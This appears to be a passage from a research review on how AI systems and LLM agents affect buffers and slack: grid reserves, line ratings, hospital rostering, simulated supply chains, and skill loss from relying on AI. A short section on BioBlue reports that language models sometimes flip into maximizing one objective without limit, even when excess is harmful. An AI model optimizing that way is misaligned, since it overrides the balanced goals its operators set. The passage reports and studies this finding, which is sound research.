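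The British grid operator has developed a similar tool to replace a calculation that it repeats only twice a year. In National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2023), the learned model recommends 380 MW less upward reserve than the existing method and the same downward reserve. The operator planned to run the model in the background before relying on it, so the 380 MW cut is proposed, not measured. Control-room staff asked for reasons along with the numbers, and the tool shows which factors, such as wind or solar forecasts, raised or lowered each recommendation.

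A follow-up project, NESO's *Regional Reserve (DRS)*, aims to estimate how much reserve each region needs. A national total can include plants whose power cannot reach the shortage because the lines in between are full. The Iberian blackout showed, in the case of voltage control, that slack in the wrong place is of little use. Moving reserve to where it is needed could therefore make the grid safer without increasing the total.

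### Power lines rated by the weather

A power line heats as it carries current, and if it gets too hot it sags. Grid operators traditionally gave each line a fixed or seasonal limit, called its rating, that assumed hot weather and little wind. On most days the line could safely carry more. Weather-based ratings let operators use this safety margin.

The gain comes from the balance between heating, which grows with the square of the current, and cooling, which grows with the gap between the line's temperature and the air's. A line that must stay below 75°C can carry about 36 percent more current in 10°C air than in 40°C air. Doubling the speed of a light wind adds roughly another 19 percent. These figures leave out sunlight and the heat that the line radiates, but they show why operators want to use the forecast.

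If an operator loads a power line to its full rating on a 10°C day and the wind turns out to be half as strong as forecast, the line would heat to about 100°C instead of 75°C. Using a cautious forecast keeps some margin, but the size of that margin then depends on how accurately the forecaster estimates the likely error. Machine learning may improve the wind forecast, but the rating comes from a physical formula that engineers used long before AI.

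In 2021, FERC ordered US grid operators to update power line ratings hourly to account for air temperature. The deadline was July 2025, though several operators have obtained more time. PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, began to include wind as well in 2022.

Fixed ratings for power lines were not always safe, since a very hot, still day can be worse than the weather they assume. On such days, a weather-based rating restores the missing margin. It can also let a region import more power in a cold snap. But if the electricity market uses that extra capacity every day, it will not be spare in an emergency. Utilities have published savings and capacity gains, but apparently no comparison of line faults before and after the change.

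### Forecasts and rosters in hospitals

University College London Hospitals uses a machine-learning tool to predict how many emergency patients will soon need a bed. Bed managers receive the forecast and make the decisions themselves. The tool's developers measured its accuracy but not whether the hospital then kept more or fewer beds free.

Indiana University Health, a group of US hospitals, has used forecasting software since 2021 to send travelling nurses from a shared pool to the hospitals most likely to run short of staff. This requires spare nurses, and the simulated English hospitals with lean rosters had almost none.

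Automated rostering can spare managers a tedious job. A manager who can see a gap weeks ahead can offer the shift to permanent staff instead of paying an agency at the last moment. Automated rules can also share out nights and weekends more evenly than a manager working from memory.

Hospitals can lose slack by accident when the software that estimates nurses' workload leaves out part of the job, such as comforting a frightened patient. A ward will then look fully staffed when it has no one to spare.

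The same software may both fill gaps sooner and set the number of nurses too low. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare nursing hours, unfilled shifts and deaths on the same wards before and after they adopted the software, much as Zaranko and colleagues did for ordinary rosters. No published study of automated rostering appears to have done this.

### Slack removed, moved and added

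| System | Effect on slack | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, stock | Removed: 1 to 2 days | Results against a simulation |
| Amazon, trial 1 | Removed: 15% | Randomized trial |
| Britain, upward reserve | Removed: 380 MW, if adopted | Recommendation |
| Belgium, upward reserve | Moved to risky hours, about 4% removed | Simulation |
| Weather-based line ratings | Moved from cool, windy hours to hot, still ones | Physical calculation |
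| Indiana, travelling nurses | Moved between hospitals | How the system works |
| Amazon, trials 2 and 3 | Added: 11% and 3% | Randomized trials |
| Belgium, automatic reserve | Added: 53 MW, then cut to 2 MW by the feedback rule | Projection |

Whether slack grows or shrinks seems to depend more on the objective, the training data and the legal minimum than on whether the system uses AI. But we can't infer from the table how common each outcome is, because organizations choose which results to publish, and a firm whose software left it short in a crisis has little reason to report it.

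Trials of this length also provide little evidence about rare failures. A three-month trial has only about a 2.5 percent chance of including the start of a once-in-a-decade disruption. Even if one occurred, a trial within a single company could not show what happens when its competitors and suppliers have also cut their stock. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a review of 333 sources on AI in engineered systems, found the same imbalance more widely. Measurable safety gains often came with new harms that were slower to appear and harder to count.

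Meanwhile, more operators are starting to use these tools. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it against the risks. Some of the data needed for better evidence is already collected. Grid operators log their emergency measures and hospitals record deaths. If they also published the date of each software change and the size of the buffer before and after it, researchers could start to compare these records with changes in the buffers.

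## Experiments with AI agents that manage stock and other buffers

Researchers have begun putting LLM agents in charge of simulated supply chains, where they can repeat the same crisis many times and track all the stock. Many of these agents build up more stock than a simple ordering rule would, although one might expect an optimizer to cut it. They often add the stock too late or in the wrong place, and their behavior can vary widely between runs of the same game.

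### The beer game

Most of these experiments use a version of the beer game, a management exercise from around 1960. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the next firm down the chain and orders more from the next firm up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players cannot talk to each other, and orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. A case in stock usually costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. The team tries to minimize its total cost.

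In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week at first and 8 a week from the fifth week on. Although demand changes only once, orders usually swing more widely at each stage from the retailer up to the factory. This is the bullwhip effect, which researchers often measure as the variance of a firm's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

This happens partly because players forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received. Suppose a wholesaler is 10 cases short and deliveries take four weeks. A player who looks only at the shelf will order 10 extra cases in each of those weeks, so 40 cases arrive to fill a gap of 10. The management scholar John Sterman documented this mistake in human players in 1989.

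LLM agents, like people, can amplify swings in orders along a supply chain. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek and GPT models in a supply chain game where demand varies randomly around a stable average and every player knows the odds, so there is little reason to overreact. The variance of orders still rose by 74 to 82 percent along the chain, although the agents were steadier than human players in comparable studies. Giving one upstream firm a stronger reasoning model lowered that firm's costs but raised the cost of the whole chain. Letting the agents see each other's stock reduced the swings.

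These swings make average stock a poor measure of safety. A firm that alternates between a full warehouse and an empty one may hold plenty of stock on average and still have none on the day of a shock.

### A typhoon that may not arrive

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested whether LLM agents build a buffer in proportion to a known risk. Their supply chain runs from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, then a wholesaler and a retailer. Customers buy 0 to 8 units a day, 4 on average.

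On day 11, every firm receives a warning that a typhoon has a 50 percent chance of closing the port. This is close to the rate for past storms, which disrupted 46 percent of the ports they passed within 400 kilometres of. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70 percent or lowers it to 30. The port authority announces its decision on day 16, and if it closes the port, no goods pass through it from day 17 to day 19. The port then needs 12 days to clear the backlog. Since deliveries take four days, only goods ordered by day 12 arrive before a closure, so the importer has two days to prepare after the warning.

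Joo and colleagues used a fixed ordering rule as a benchmark. Each day, it orders enough to bring stock, including goods on order, back to a target. A three-day closure deprives the importer of about 12 units of supply, so a warning of a 50 percent chance of closure implies an expected shortage of 6 units. Over 1,000 simulated runs of customer demand, the best response was for the importer to add a buffer of 3 units, half the expected shortage, which cut the chain's average cost by about 1 percent. Adding all 6 units saved nothing. When all four firms added a buffer, costs rose at every buffer size tested.

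The researchers then had four language models run the chain on ten of these demand paths, with and without the warnings. In each chain, the same model controlled all four firms as separate agents, with instructions to minimize the whole chain's cost. The table gives extra orders as a multiple of the amount the benchmark orders when the importer adds the full 6 units. The ranges cover the two possible updates.

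| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra orders after the warning | Effect of warnings on average cost | Paths on which warnings raised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, half-size buffer | 593 | 0.5 | 8 lower | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 0.9–1.1 | 17 higher | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 1.8–2.3 | 26 higher | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 3.3–3.9 | 62 higher | 10 of 10 |
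| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 2.4–2.7 | 169 higher | 10 of 10 |

The warnings raised average cost in all four LLM chains, but the increase was statistically significant only for Opus and Sonnet. Ten paths are too few to tell a small loss from chance, so the warnings may have made no real difference to the other two. Terra ordered about as much extra stock as the full-buffer benchmark, so not all current models over-order.

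Each extra order looked modest, but the agents placed them day after day. On day 11, the Sonnet retailer explained that it was ordering slightly more than usual "to build a small buffer". In three of the chains, even the wholesaler and retailer stocked up, although neither buys through the port. When the port stayed open, the chains were left with the surplus. These false alarms caused between 44 and 90 percent of each chain's loss.

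On average, no LLM chain benefited from the warnings, even when the port did close. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler's orders drained the importer's stock, and the importer could not restock while the port was shut. When the storm hit as forecast, the importer's backlog tripled. The Sonnet agents also kept ordering heavily during the closure. They gave goods on order at most 27 percent of the weight they gave goods in stock, compared with 34 percent for Sterman's human players and 69 to 90 percent for Terra.

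Large everyday stocks protected the Opus and Sonnet chains, but at a high cost. A closure without warning raised their costs by about 15, compared with 55 for the fixed rule. In normal weather, however, the Opus chain cost 259 more than the rule and the Sonnet chain 458 more, mainly because they held more stock.

That judgement depends on how much a shortage costs. In this game, a missing unit costs only twice as much per day as a spare one, compared with 43 times as much in the hospital pharmacy example. When Joo and colleagues doubled the shortage cost for the fixed rule, the best buffer was still no more than half the expected shortage. They did not test the LLM agents with shortages as costly as those of a vital medicine.

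### Alerts about drug shortages

*ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a drug market in which LLM agents act as the manufacturers, the US drug regulator and a group of hospital buyers. It compares a regulator that issues an alert only after confirming a shortage with one that warns early of possible shortages. With early warnings, the buyers' average stockpiling rose from 7.7 percent to 16.9 percent, while total supply barely changed.

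The buyers had instructions to put patient safety first, and running out cost them more than holding stock. The manufacturers had instructions to maximize profit. They rarely added capacity after an early warning because they were unsure of future demand, and they invested less in markets with more competitors. Agents running on the same model therefore built up stock or held back on capacity depending on their objective. The manufacturers' behavior fits the argument that suppliers underinvest in spare capacity when much of the benefit goes to others.

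The size of the effect is less certain. Cui and colleagues tested early warnings on real shortages with no reported cause, but their simulation reproduced these shortages poorly, ending them 35 percent too soon on average. The study also uses LLM agents in place of human buyers. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) compared older language models with people in nine published management experiments. The models usually reproduced the direction of human biases but often missed how widely responses varied. In a drug shortage, a few very frightened buyers can take much of the supply, so the average response may be a poor guide.

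### Low average costs, unstable results

The most favorable results for LLM agents come from Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. They compared agents in the beer game with teams drawn from more than 100 Georgia Tech students. In the best setup, a small Qwen model was given the current customer demand and had a spending limit. Its average cost was 652, about 80 percent below the student average of 3,207.

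A few disastrous games raised the student average, even after Long and colleagues excluded one extreme case. Compared with the median student team, which spent 1,735, the saving is about 62 percent. The best agents still did slightly better on average than the best student team, which spent 696. GPT-5 mini without help averaged 2,142, less than the student average but more than the median team.

Long and colleagues also ran each model 30 times in an identical 25-week game, without a spending limit or shared information.

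| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |

The differences between runs grew over the weeks and from the retailer up to the factory. Long and colleagues call this pattern "agent bullwhip". It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so it came from the agents' own decisions. Asking the model 10 or 100 times for each order and taking the most common answer did not help, which suggests that the agents lacked a sound ordering policy and weren't just making random slips.

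Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, found even larger differences between runs in a similar four-firm chain. When GPT-6 Luna replayed one game with the same customer demand and the same supplier fire, the supplier's bullwhip ratio was 8 in the first run and 134 in the second. A researcher who saw only one of these runs could have drawn a confident but wrong conclusion about how the model responds to a fire.

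Some calls to the models failed, in a few cases because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning and gave no answer. The simulator treated each failed call as an order for zero units. A real ordering system with the same default would let its stock run down even though no agent had decided to cut it.

### Further training and spending limits

Long and colleagues found two ways to make the agents more reliable. One was reinforcement learning on simulated beer games. The training program plays a group of games, compares their costs, and makes the model more likely to repeat the decisions that led to lower costs. All four firms used a single model that learned from every position in the chain. For Qwen-3 4B, training cut the average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the highest cost in 30 runs from 2,847 to 1,353. After training, no firm ordered 100 cases or more in any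 week.

When each firm had its own model, trained only on that firm's costs, the supply chains did worse than chains with no extra training. Real firms rarely share their costs with suppliers, and each would probably train its own agent on its own accounts.

The other method was a spending limit, which prevents panic orders without any training. A limit tied to twice total customer demand cut the untrained model's average cost by 22 percent and its highest cost by 45 percent. But a limit applies to sensible orders as well as panic orders, so if it is too tight, it will also stop an agent from stocking up before a real disruption. Long and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a limit is harder to set when demand is uncertain.

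### Agents that hold too little

Some LLM agents hold too little stock rather than too much. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave five models the newsvendor problem for a high-profit product, for which the right order is above average demand. Most ordered too close to the average, a mistake people also make. If average demand were 100 and the right order were 120, the measured biases would lead GPT-4.1 to order about 112, GPT-4o about 100 and DeepSeek-V3 about 92. GPT-4.1 would hold less safety stock than it should, and the other two would hold none. Prompting the models to reflect before answering reduced the bias.

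In a longer task with uncertain demand and delivery times, DeepSeek-V3 kept enough stock to cover 1.7 periods of demand on average and ran out in 54 percent of periods. Qwen-2.5-72B kept enough for 6.8 periods and ran out in 26 percent. GPT-4.1 ran out about as often as Qwen but kept enough for only 2.4 periods. Most of Qwen's extra stock therefore seems to have provided no extra protection, probably because it arrived at the wrong times.

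The agents in Amar's experiment also let stock run down. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39 to 60 percent of their decisions, then reordered in large batches, although the game gave no discount for large orders. Every model still filled at least 94 percent of customer orders in every game, including those with the fire, so the chain as a whole had enough stock for a three-period shutdown.

### Keeping several needs in balance

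An agent that manages buffers must keep several quantities near their targets. A hospital needs enough spare beds, money and rested staff, and a large surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models on simple tasks of this kind, modelled on biological and economic needs. They found that the runaway optimization that safety researchers fear from reinforcement learning also occurs in LLMs. According to a follow-up post, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, the models "occasionally flip" over long runs into maximizing a single objective without limit, even in tasks where too much of something is harmful.

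This result is the closest experimental match to the fear that an AI system will sacrifice everything except its main objective. Simple benchmark tasks can't establish how often that would happen in a real warehouse or hospital. But a stock-control agent makes thousands of decisions a year, so even a rare switch to pursuing one objective could empty a buffer before anyone noticed. If that objective were avoiding shortages, the agent would instead keep adding stock without limit.

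### Why the agents do not behave as the theory predicts

The ordering experiments charge the agents for shortages, which gives the agents a reason to hold stock. The experiments therefore do not test the theorem that an optimizer uses up whatever its objective leaves out. In that case, the theory predicts that a good optimizer will hold the amount of stock that minimizes cost, which may be a lot or a little.

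These agents were poor optimizers. A simple rule beat all four models in the typhoon experiment, and the Sonnet chain cost 77 percent more than the rule even in normal weather. The theorem describes a system that optimizes its objective as fully as possible, but an untrained LLM agent falls well short of that. It may overstock because it can read a warning and react as a person would, or because it loses track of what it has ordered.

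Training on cost would probably remove much of this excess. In the beer game, holding one case at each of the four firms for 25 weeks costs $50. The Qwen chain's total cost after training was $952, so its firms held at most 19 cases each on average, compared with at most 32 before training. The model may have cut its stock, but the saving could also have come from fewer unfilled orders.

The amount of stock a trained agent keeps would depend on the shocks in its training. Long and colleagues trained their model on random demand without supply failures, so the training did not reward keeping stock for a port closure. In the Amazon trials, the learned policies held more stock than the existing system only when their training had included supplier shortfalls. LLM agents trained to reduce costs would probably follow the same pattern. The hoarding seen in these experiments is therefore only weakly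 reassuring, because firms have good reason to train agents not to do it.

However, training may not keep agents' orders steady. Jiang and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learning programs to maximize each firm's profit, and these still produced a bullwhip effect. If each firm trains its own agent, the supply chain could have both thin buffers and large swings in orders.

### What the simulations leave out

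In the typhoon game, every agent knows that customers will never buy more than 8 units a day. The main danger has a 50 percent chance of occurring, and a warning always comes first. The hardest cases for slack, however, are rare shocks that nobody has forecast. Because each game lasts 40 days, a once-in-a-decade disruption would begin in only about one of every 90 games.

Short games also leave no time for the gradual trimming of buffers that worries critics of lean operation. Agents don't go through ten calm years in which a buffer looks like waste, or face a competitor that has already cut its own. In most of these games, agents can change only their orders, so they can undo a mistake within weeks. They cannot make cuts that take much longer to reverse, such as closing a warehouse, dropping a second supplier or dismissing the night shift.

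None of these ordering experiments included a closer test, in which researchers would give an agent a reserve without stating its purpose in the instructions, reward the agent for low costs through a long quiet period, and then introduce the shock that the reserve was meant to absorb. They could also vary whether the agent can find an old memo explaining the reserve, and whether it has been trained further on cost.

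## Staff and skills as a fallback when AI fails

People who can do a job by hand are a form of redundancy, because they can take over when an automated system stops working. An organization can lose this fallback if it employs fewer of these people or if the ones it still employs get out of practice.

The effects of the two losses multiply. Suppose 12 planners can each schedule 10 deliveries an hour by hand, and their firm then gives the work to an AI system. The table shows how many deliveries an hour the firm could still schedule during an outage.

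| Planners still employed | In practice | Out of practice, at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |

An auditor can see the first loss in the payroll. Nobody may notice the second until someone has to do the work by hand.

### Fewer people who can take over

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how an organization can lose its skilled staff. AI produces work that looks as good as the staff's, so managers conclude that they no longer need the skill behind it. They hire fewer beginners, and experienced people have nobody to train before they leave. Replacing those experts can take years.

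Rohde's argument is conceptual and includes no new data. One of the examples is Salesforce, which said AI had reduced some of its hiring needs in engineering and customer service. The examples show firms choosing to employ fewer people, but they don't show whether those firms later failed to cope with an outage.

An automated system at Delta Air Lines failed on 22 November 2026, the Sunday before Thanksgiving. The system calculates each plane's weight and load distribution, which an airline has to do before a flight leaves because a badly balanced plane can be unsafe to fly. Staff used "manual workarounds" to get flights out, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Issue with automation system causes Delta flight delays in Atlanta* (2026). Delta had the system working again that afternoon, but by then the failure had delayed more than 1,600 flights, and 49 percent of Delta's flights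 that day ran more than 15 minutes late (ABC News' *Equipment outage in Atlanta causes over 1,600 Delta flight delays* (2026)).

Delta's failure illustrates that a fallback may keep an operation going only at reduced speed. Airline passengers can wait a few hours, but a fallback that slow would be useless for balancing a power grid. The failure is not evidence of harm by AI, because neither report mentions AI or indicates that Delta had cut the staff who could do the calculations or let them get out of practice.

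### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of the second loss. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will try to remove them, but still leaves them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate" (quoted in Inner Airmanship, 2018). One of those tasks is taking over when the automation fails.

Taking over from a failed system requires manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to find the fault. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant's output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. The operator is also likely to face a hard case, because the machine has been handling the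 easy ones. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling.

Better automation can make staff a worse fallback, because operators get little practice at taking over when the system seldom fails. Their skills can fade without anyone deciding to reduce them, unlike a buffer of stock, which managers have to choose to cut.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

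In a US survey reported by Scientific American, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. There is much less evidence that health workers have lost skills this way.

The best-known study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed AI that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

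In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

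A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important omission. Zhou also notes that some patients in the later group may not have been randomly assigned to an examination without AI.

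The results with AI switched on raise the same doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients examined with AI, a lower rate than before they had AI, although the difference could be due to chance. Since AI usually raises detection, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have become less attentive whether or not the AI was on.

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors still did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI, and experts do not usually forget a skill within three months while using it that often. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. If so, their performance might recover quickly once they could no longer rely on AI.

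A Norwegian trial gives some support to this idea. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the percentages in the table are not directly comparable between countries.

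| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly worse. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp, compared with the 31 percent fall estimated in the Polish study. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary.

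The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring about outages. AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. In an outage, staff also have to manage from their first day without AI. The last phase lasted long enough for most doctors to do dozens of examinations, so an average over that period could hide a bad first week.

Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held steady over three years at a hospital that used AI. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors can also improve over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

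### Beginners who never learn the skill

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library none of them knew. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

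Scores seemed to depend on how developers used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But the developers chose their own approach, so the more capable ones may have asked better questions. The trial also covered only one session, so it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library.

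This trial is more convincing than the Polish comparison because it was randomized, but it concerns a different problem. An organization can rely on its experienced staff for years while their replacements learn less than they did. It then loses its fallback as the experienced staff retire, even if nobody forgets anything.

### A model of long-run skill loss

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a simulation of what might happen over a much longer time. It describes human capability, H, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D:

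change in H = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which requires practice and is slow for people who know almost nothing. The second is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants α and β control how fast people learn and forget, respectively.

Suppose β is a quarter of α and people always delegate the same share of their tasks. Capability then settles at 0.75 if they delegate half, 0.28 if they delegate three quarters and 0.01 if they delegate nine tenths. The harm from a modest increase in delegation can therefore be small or large, depending on how much people already delegate.

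In the full simulation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate too. With AI capability set at 0.9 and no AI failures, human capability fell to 0.127 in the long run. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, the outages forced people to practise, and human capability settled at 0.346. That is 2.7 times as high, but only just above 0.3, the level Park and colleagues treat as collapse.

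These numbers come from a model, not from measurements of people. The equation already assumes that practice preserves skill, so the simulation adds only an estimate of how much. Under other settings, outages improved capability by 1.2 to 11 times. Park and colleagues based one forgetting rate on the Polish colonoscopy study and another on a flight simulator test that 38 percent of pilots failed. They treated that failure rate as a 38 percent loss of capability. They describe the model's central prediction, a sudden collapse once AI capability passes about 0.85, as a hypothesis.

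The simulation also measures only capability, not the harm done during an outage, so it supports planned practice more strongly than it supports unreliable AI.

### Skills that need no preserving

A manual skill is most valuable as a fallback when the work cannot wait, there is no other backup, and one failure could stop every copy of the AI system at once. Few offices still need anyone who is quick at long division, because calculators are cheap and do not all fail on the same day. A hospital can usually postpone a screening colonoscopy until its software works again, but a patient whose ventilator fails needs help breathing immediately. The breathing bag beside the ventilator is useful only if someone on the ward knows how to use it.

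Even a real loss of skill may be worth accepting. One reaction to the Polish study, quoted in The Hospitalist, was to ask whether the trade-off between what AI adds and what it takes away is acceptable. In a review of 44 trials cited by Zhou, AI raised adenoma detection from 36.7 to 44.7 percent, a gain of 8 points. If doctors' detection rate without AI also fell by 6 points, average detection would still improve as long as the AI worked for more than 43 percent of colonoscopies.

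Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials overstate the gain, because the doctors in the comparison groups may have lost skill through using AI. If those trials already included the full 6-point loss, the real gain would be only 2 points, and the AI would have to work 75 percent of the time to break even. Most hospital software is far more reliable than that, so the calculation favors using AI, but it covers only average detection, not work that must continue during an outage.

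People can also use the time AI saves them to learn something else. Park and colleagues modelled this with two skills. When AI could do only one and people put all the freed time into the other, total capability rose slightly. The benefit disappeared once AI could do both.

Staff may still need a skill to supervise AI even if they no longer need it as a fallback. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the developers who used AI were weakest at finding errors, the skill they would need to check the AI's code.

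### Whether drills work

After the Polish study, experts called for regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder. The US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. No published trial appears to have tested whether such practice keeps people from losing skills they have handed over to AI, so the evidence comes from related cases.

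In a 2016 simulator study of 126 airline pilots, Haslbeck and Hoermann found that long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted their accuracy better than total experience did. These results support drills, although the pilots were not randomly assigned to their routes.

Drills also have to cover the skills that staff are likely to lose. Park and colleagues cite research in which pilots kept their hand-flying skills fairly well but lost some of the mental skills that automation had taken over, such as awareness of the plane's situation. More hand flying might do little to restore those mental skills. A drill for AI failure should likewise make hospital planners decide which patients to admit first, not just fill in the forms by hand.

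The Polish doctors did almost half their colonoscopies without AI, which is more practice than any likely drill would provide. If their detection fell because of AI, practice alone did not protect them. Feedback on what they had missed might have helped more.

In Park and colleagues' model, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raised long-run capability from 0.159 to 0.305, and requiring 40 percent raised it to 0.528. But if AI doubles a worker's output, a quota of one day a week without it lowers weekly output by 10 percent. A one-hour drill each month takes less than 1 percent of working time, but the model does not show whether so little practice would be enough.

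Practice time is a form of slack, and automated rostering software that counts only completed work could remove it as unproductive. Drills also can't replace missing staff. Even two fully practised planners can schedule only 20 of the 120 deliveries, though a drill would expose that shortfall before an outage did.

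## Expert judgements on whether lost slack could lead to catastrophe

No blackout, shortage or software failure has brought down food, power and health care worldwide. Researchers therefore can't study such a collapse the way economists studied the Japanese earthquake, and must rely on expert judgement and scenarios to assess whether lost slack could cause one.

In a formal expert elicitation, researchers choose experts by stated criteria and ask each one separately for probabilities. They often add test questions with known answers so they can give more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. In scenario analysis, analysts follow an imagined chain of events and ask at each step what could stop it, usually without producing probabilities. This can reveal a dependency that no accident has yet exposed, such as a hospital generator's reliance on a fuel supplier that needs grid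 power to run its pumps.

Both methods give weak evidence about global catastrophe. Experts can't check their forecasts of civilizational collapse against outcomes, as weather forecasters do every day. They also read the same papers, so agreement among ten experts may be little better evidence than one opinion. Small disagreements about each step toward catastrophe also multiply. Suppose a path has four steps, and two experts estimate how likely each step is once the one before it has happened. If one expert says 20 percent for every step and the other says 40 percent, the probability of the whole path is 0.16 percent for the first and 2.6 percent for the second, a 16-fold difference. No data exist to settle which expert is right.

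### An assessment with six interviews

In December 2025, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's computer science society, published *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an "expert assessment" by Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025). They list "systemic erosion of resilience" as a separate danger, alongside cascading failures, that could result from spreading AI widely. They argue that essential systems combining nature and society, such as farming, often depend on diversity and redundancy, which short-term optimization tends to remove.

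Despite its label, the assessment is mainly a literature review, not a formal elicitation, and the first author selected the sources without a systematic protocol. The researchers added six interviews, two on farming and biodiversity, two on oil and gas, and two on waste sorting. They found candidates through publications, conference programs and professional networks, and chose interviewees for their expertise, work experience or published research. The interviews took place between August and October 2025 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The questions followed the framework the researchers were developing from the literature, so it is less surprising that the answers fit it. Schön and colleagues write that the interviews are "not intended as primary empirical evidence".

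Their passage on resilience quotes only one of the six experts, a specialist in food and water security, who said that relying too heavily on any one technique makes people less resilient. The specialist also warned that farmers who come to depend on AI could suffer if they lose access to it. This warning is closer to the problem of lost skills than to that of an optimizer trimming stocks.

Some of the other interviews weaken the case that lost slack could lead to catastrophe. One waste-sorting expert said that a model trained at one plant had failed at another nearby, and a second described a company that gave up trying to build a single model for all plants, so such firms are unlikely to use identical software everywhere. Some of their customers also maximize throughput within limits on purity and on how much material they recover, so these optimizers are constrained on factors that a simple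 objective would leave out.

### Where the claim comes from

Schön and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) on the conflict between efficiency and resilience. That article was based on two expert workshops held in 2019, according to the Beijer Institute's *AI in farming can create new sustainability risks* (2021). The 2025 assessment by Schön and colleagues therefore partly restates an earlier expert judgement, and the two should not count as independent support.

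Galaz and colleagues wrote about living systems. A landscape managed for high yields of a few crops loses species that pollinate plants, control pests and break down dead matter. A drought or a new pest can then push it abruptly into a worse state, sometimes permanently. Industrial farming did much of this damage without AI, but Galaz and colleagues expect that AI could speed it up because automation seems most profitable on large farms, which gives investors a reason to favor larger and simpler landscapes.

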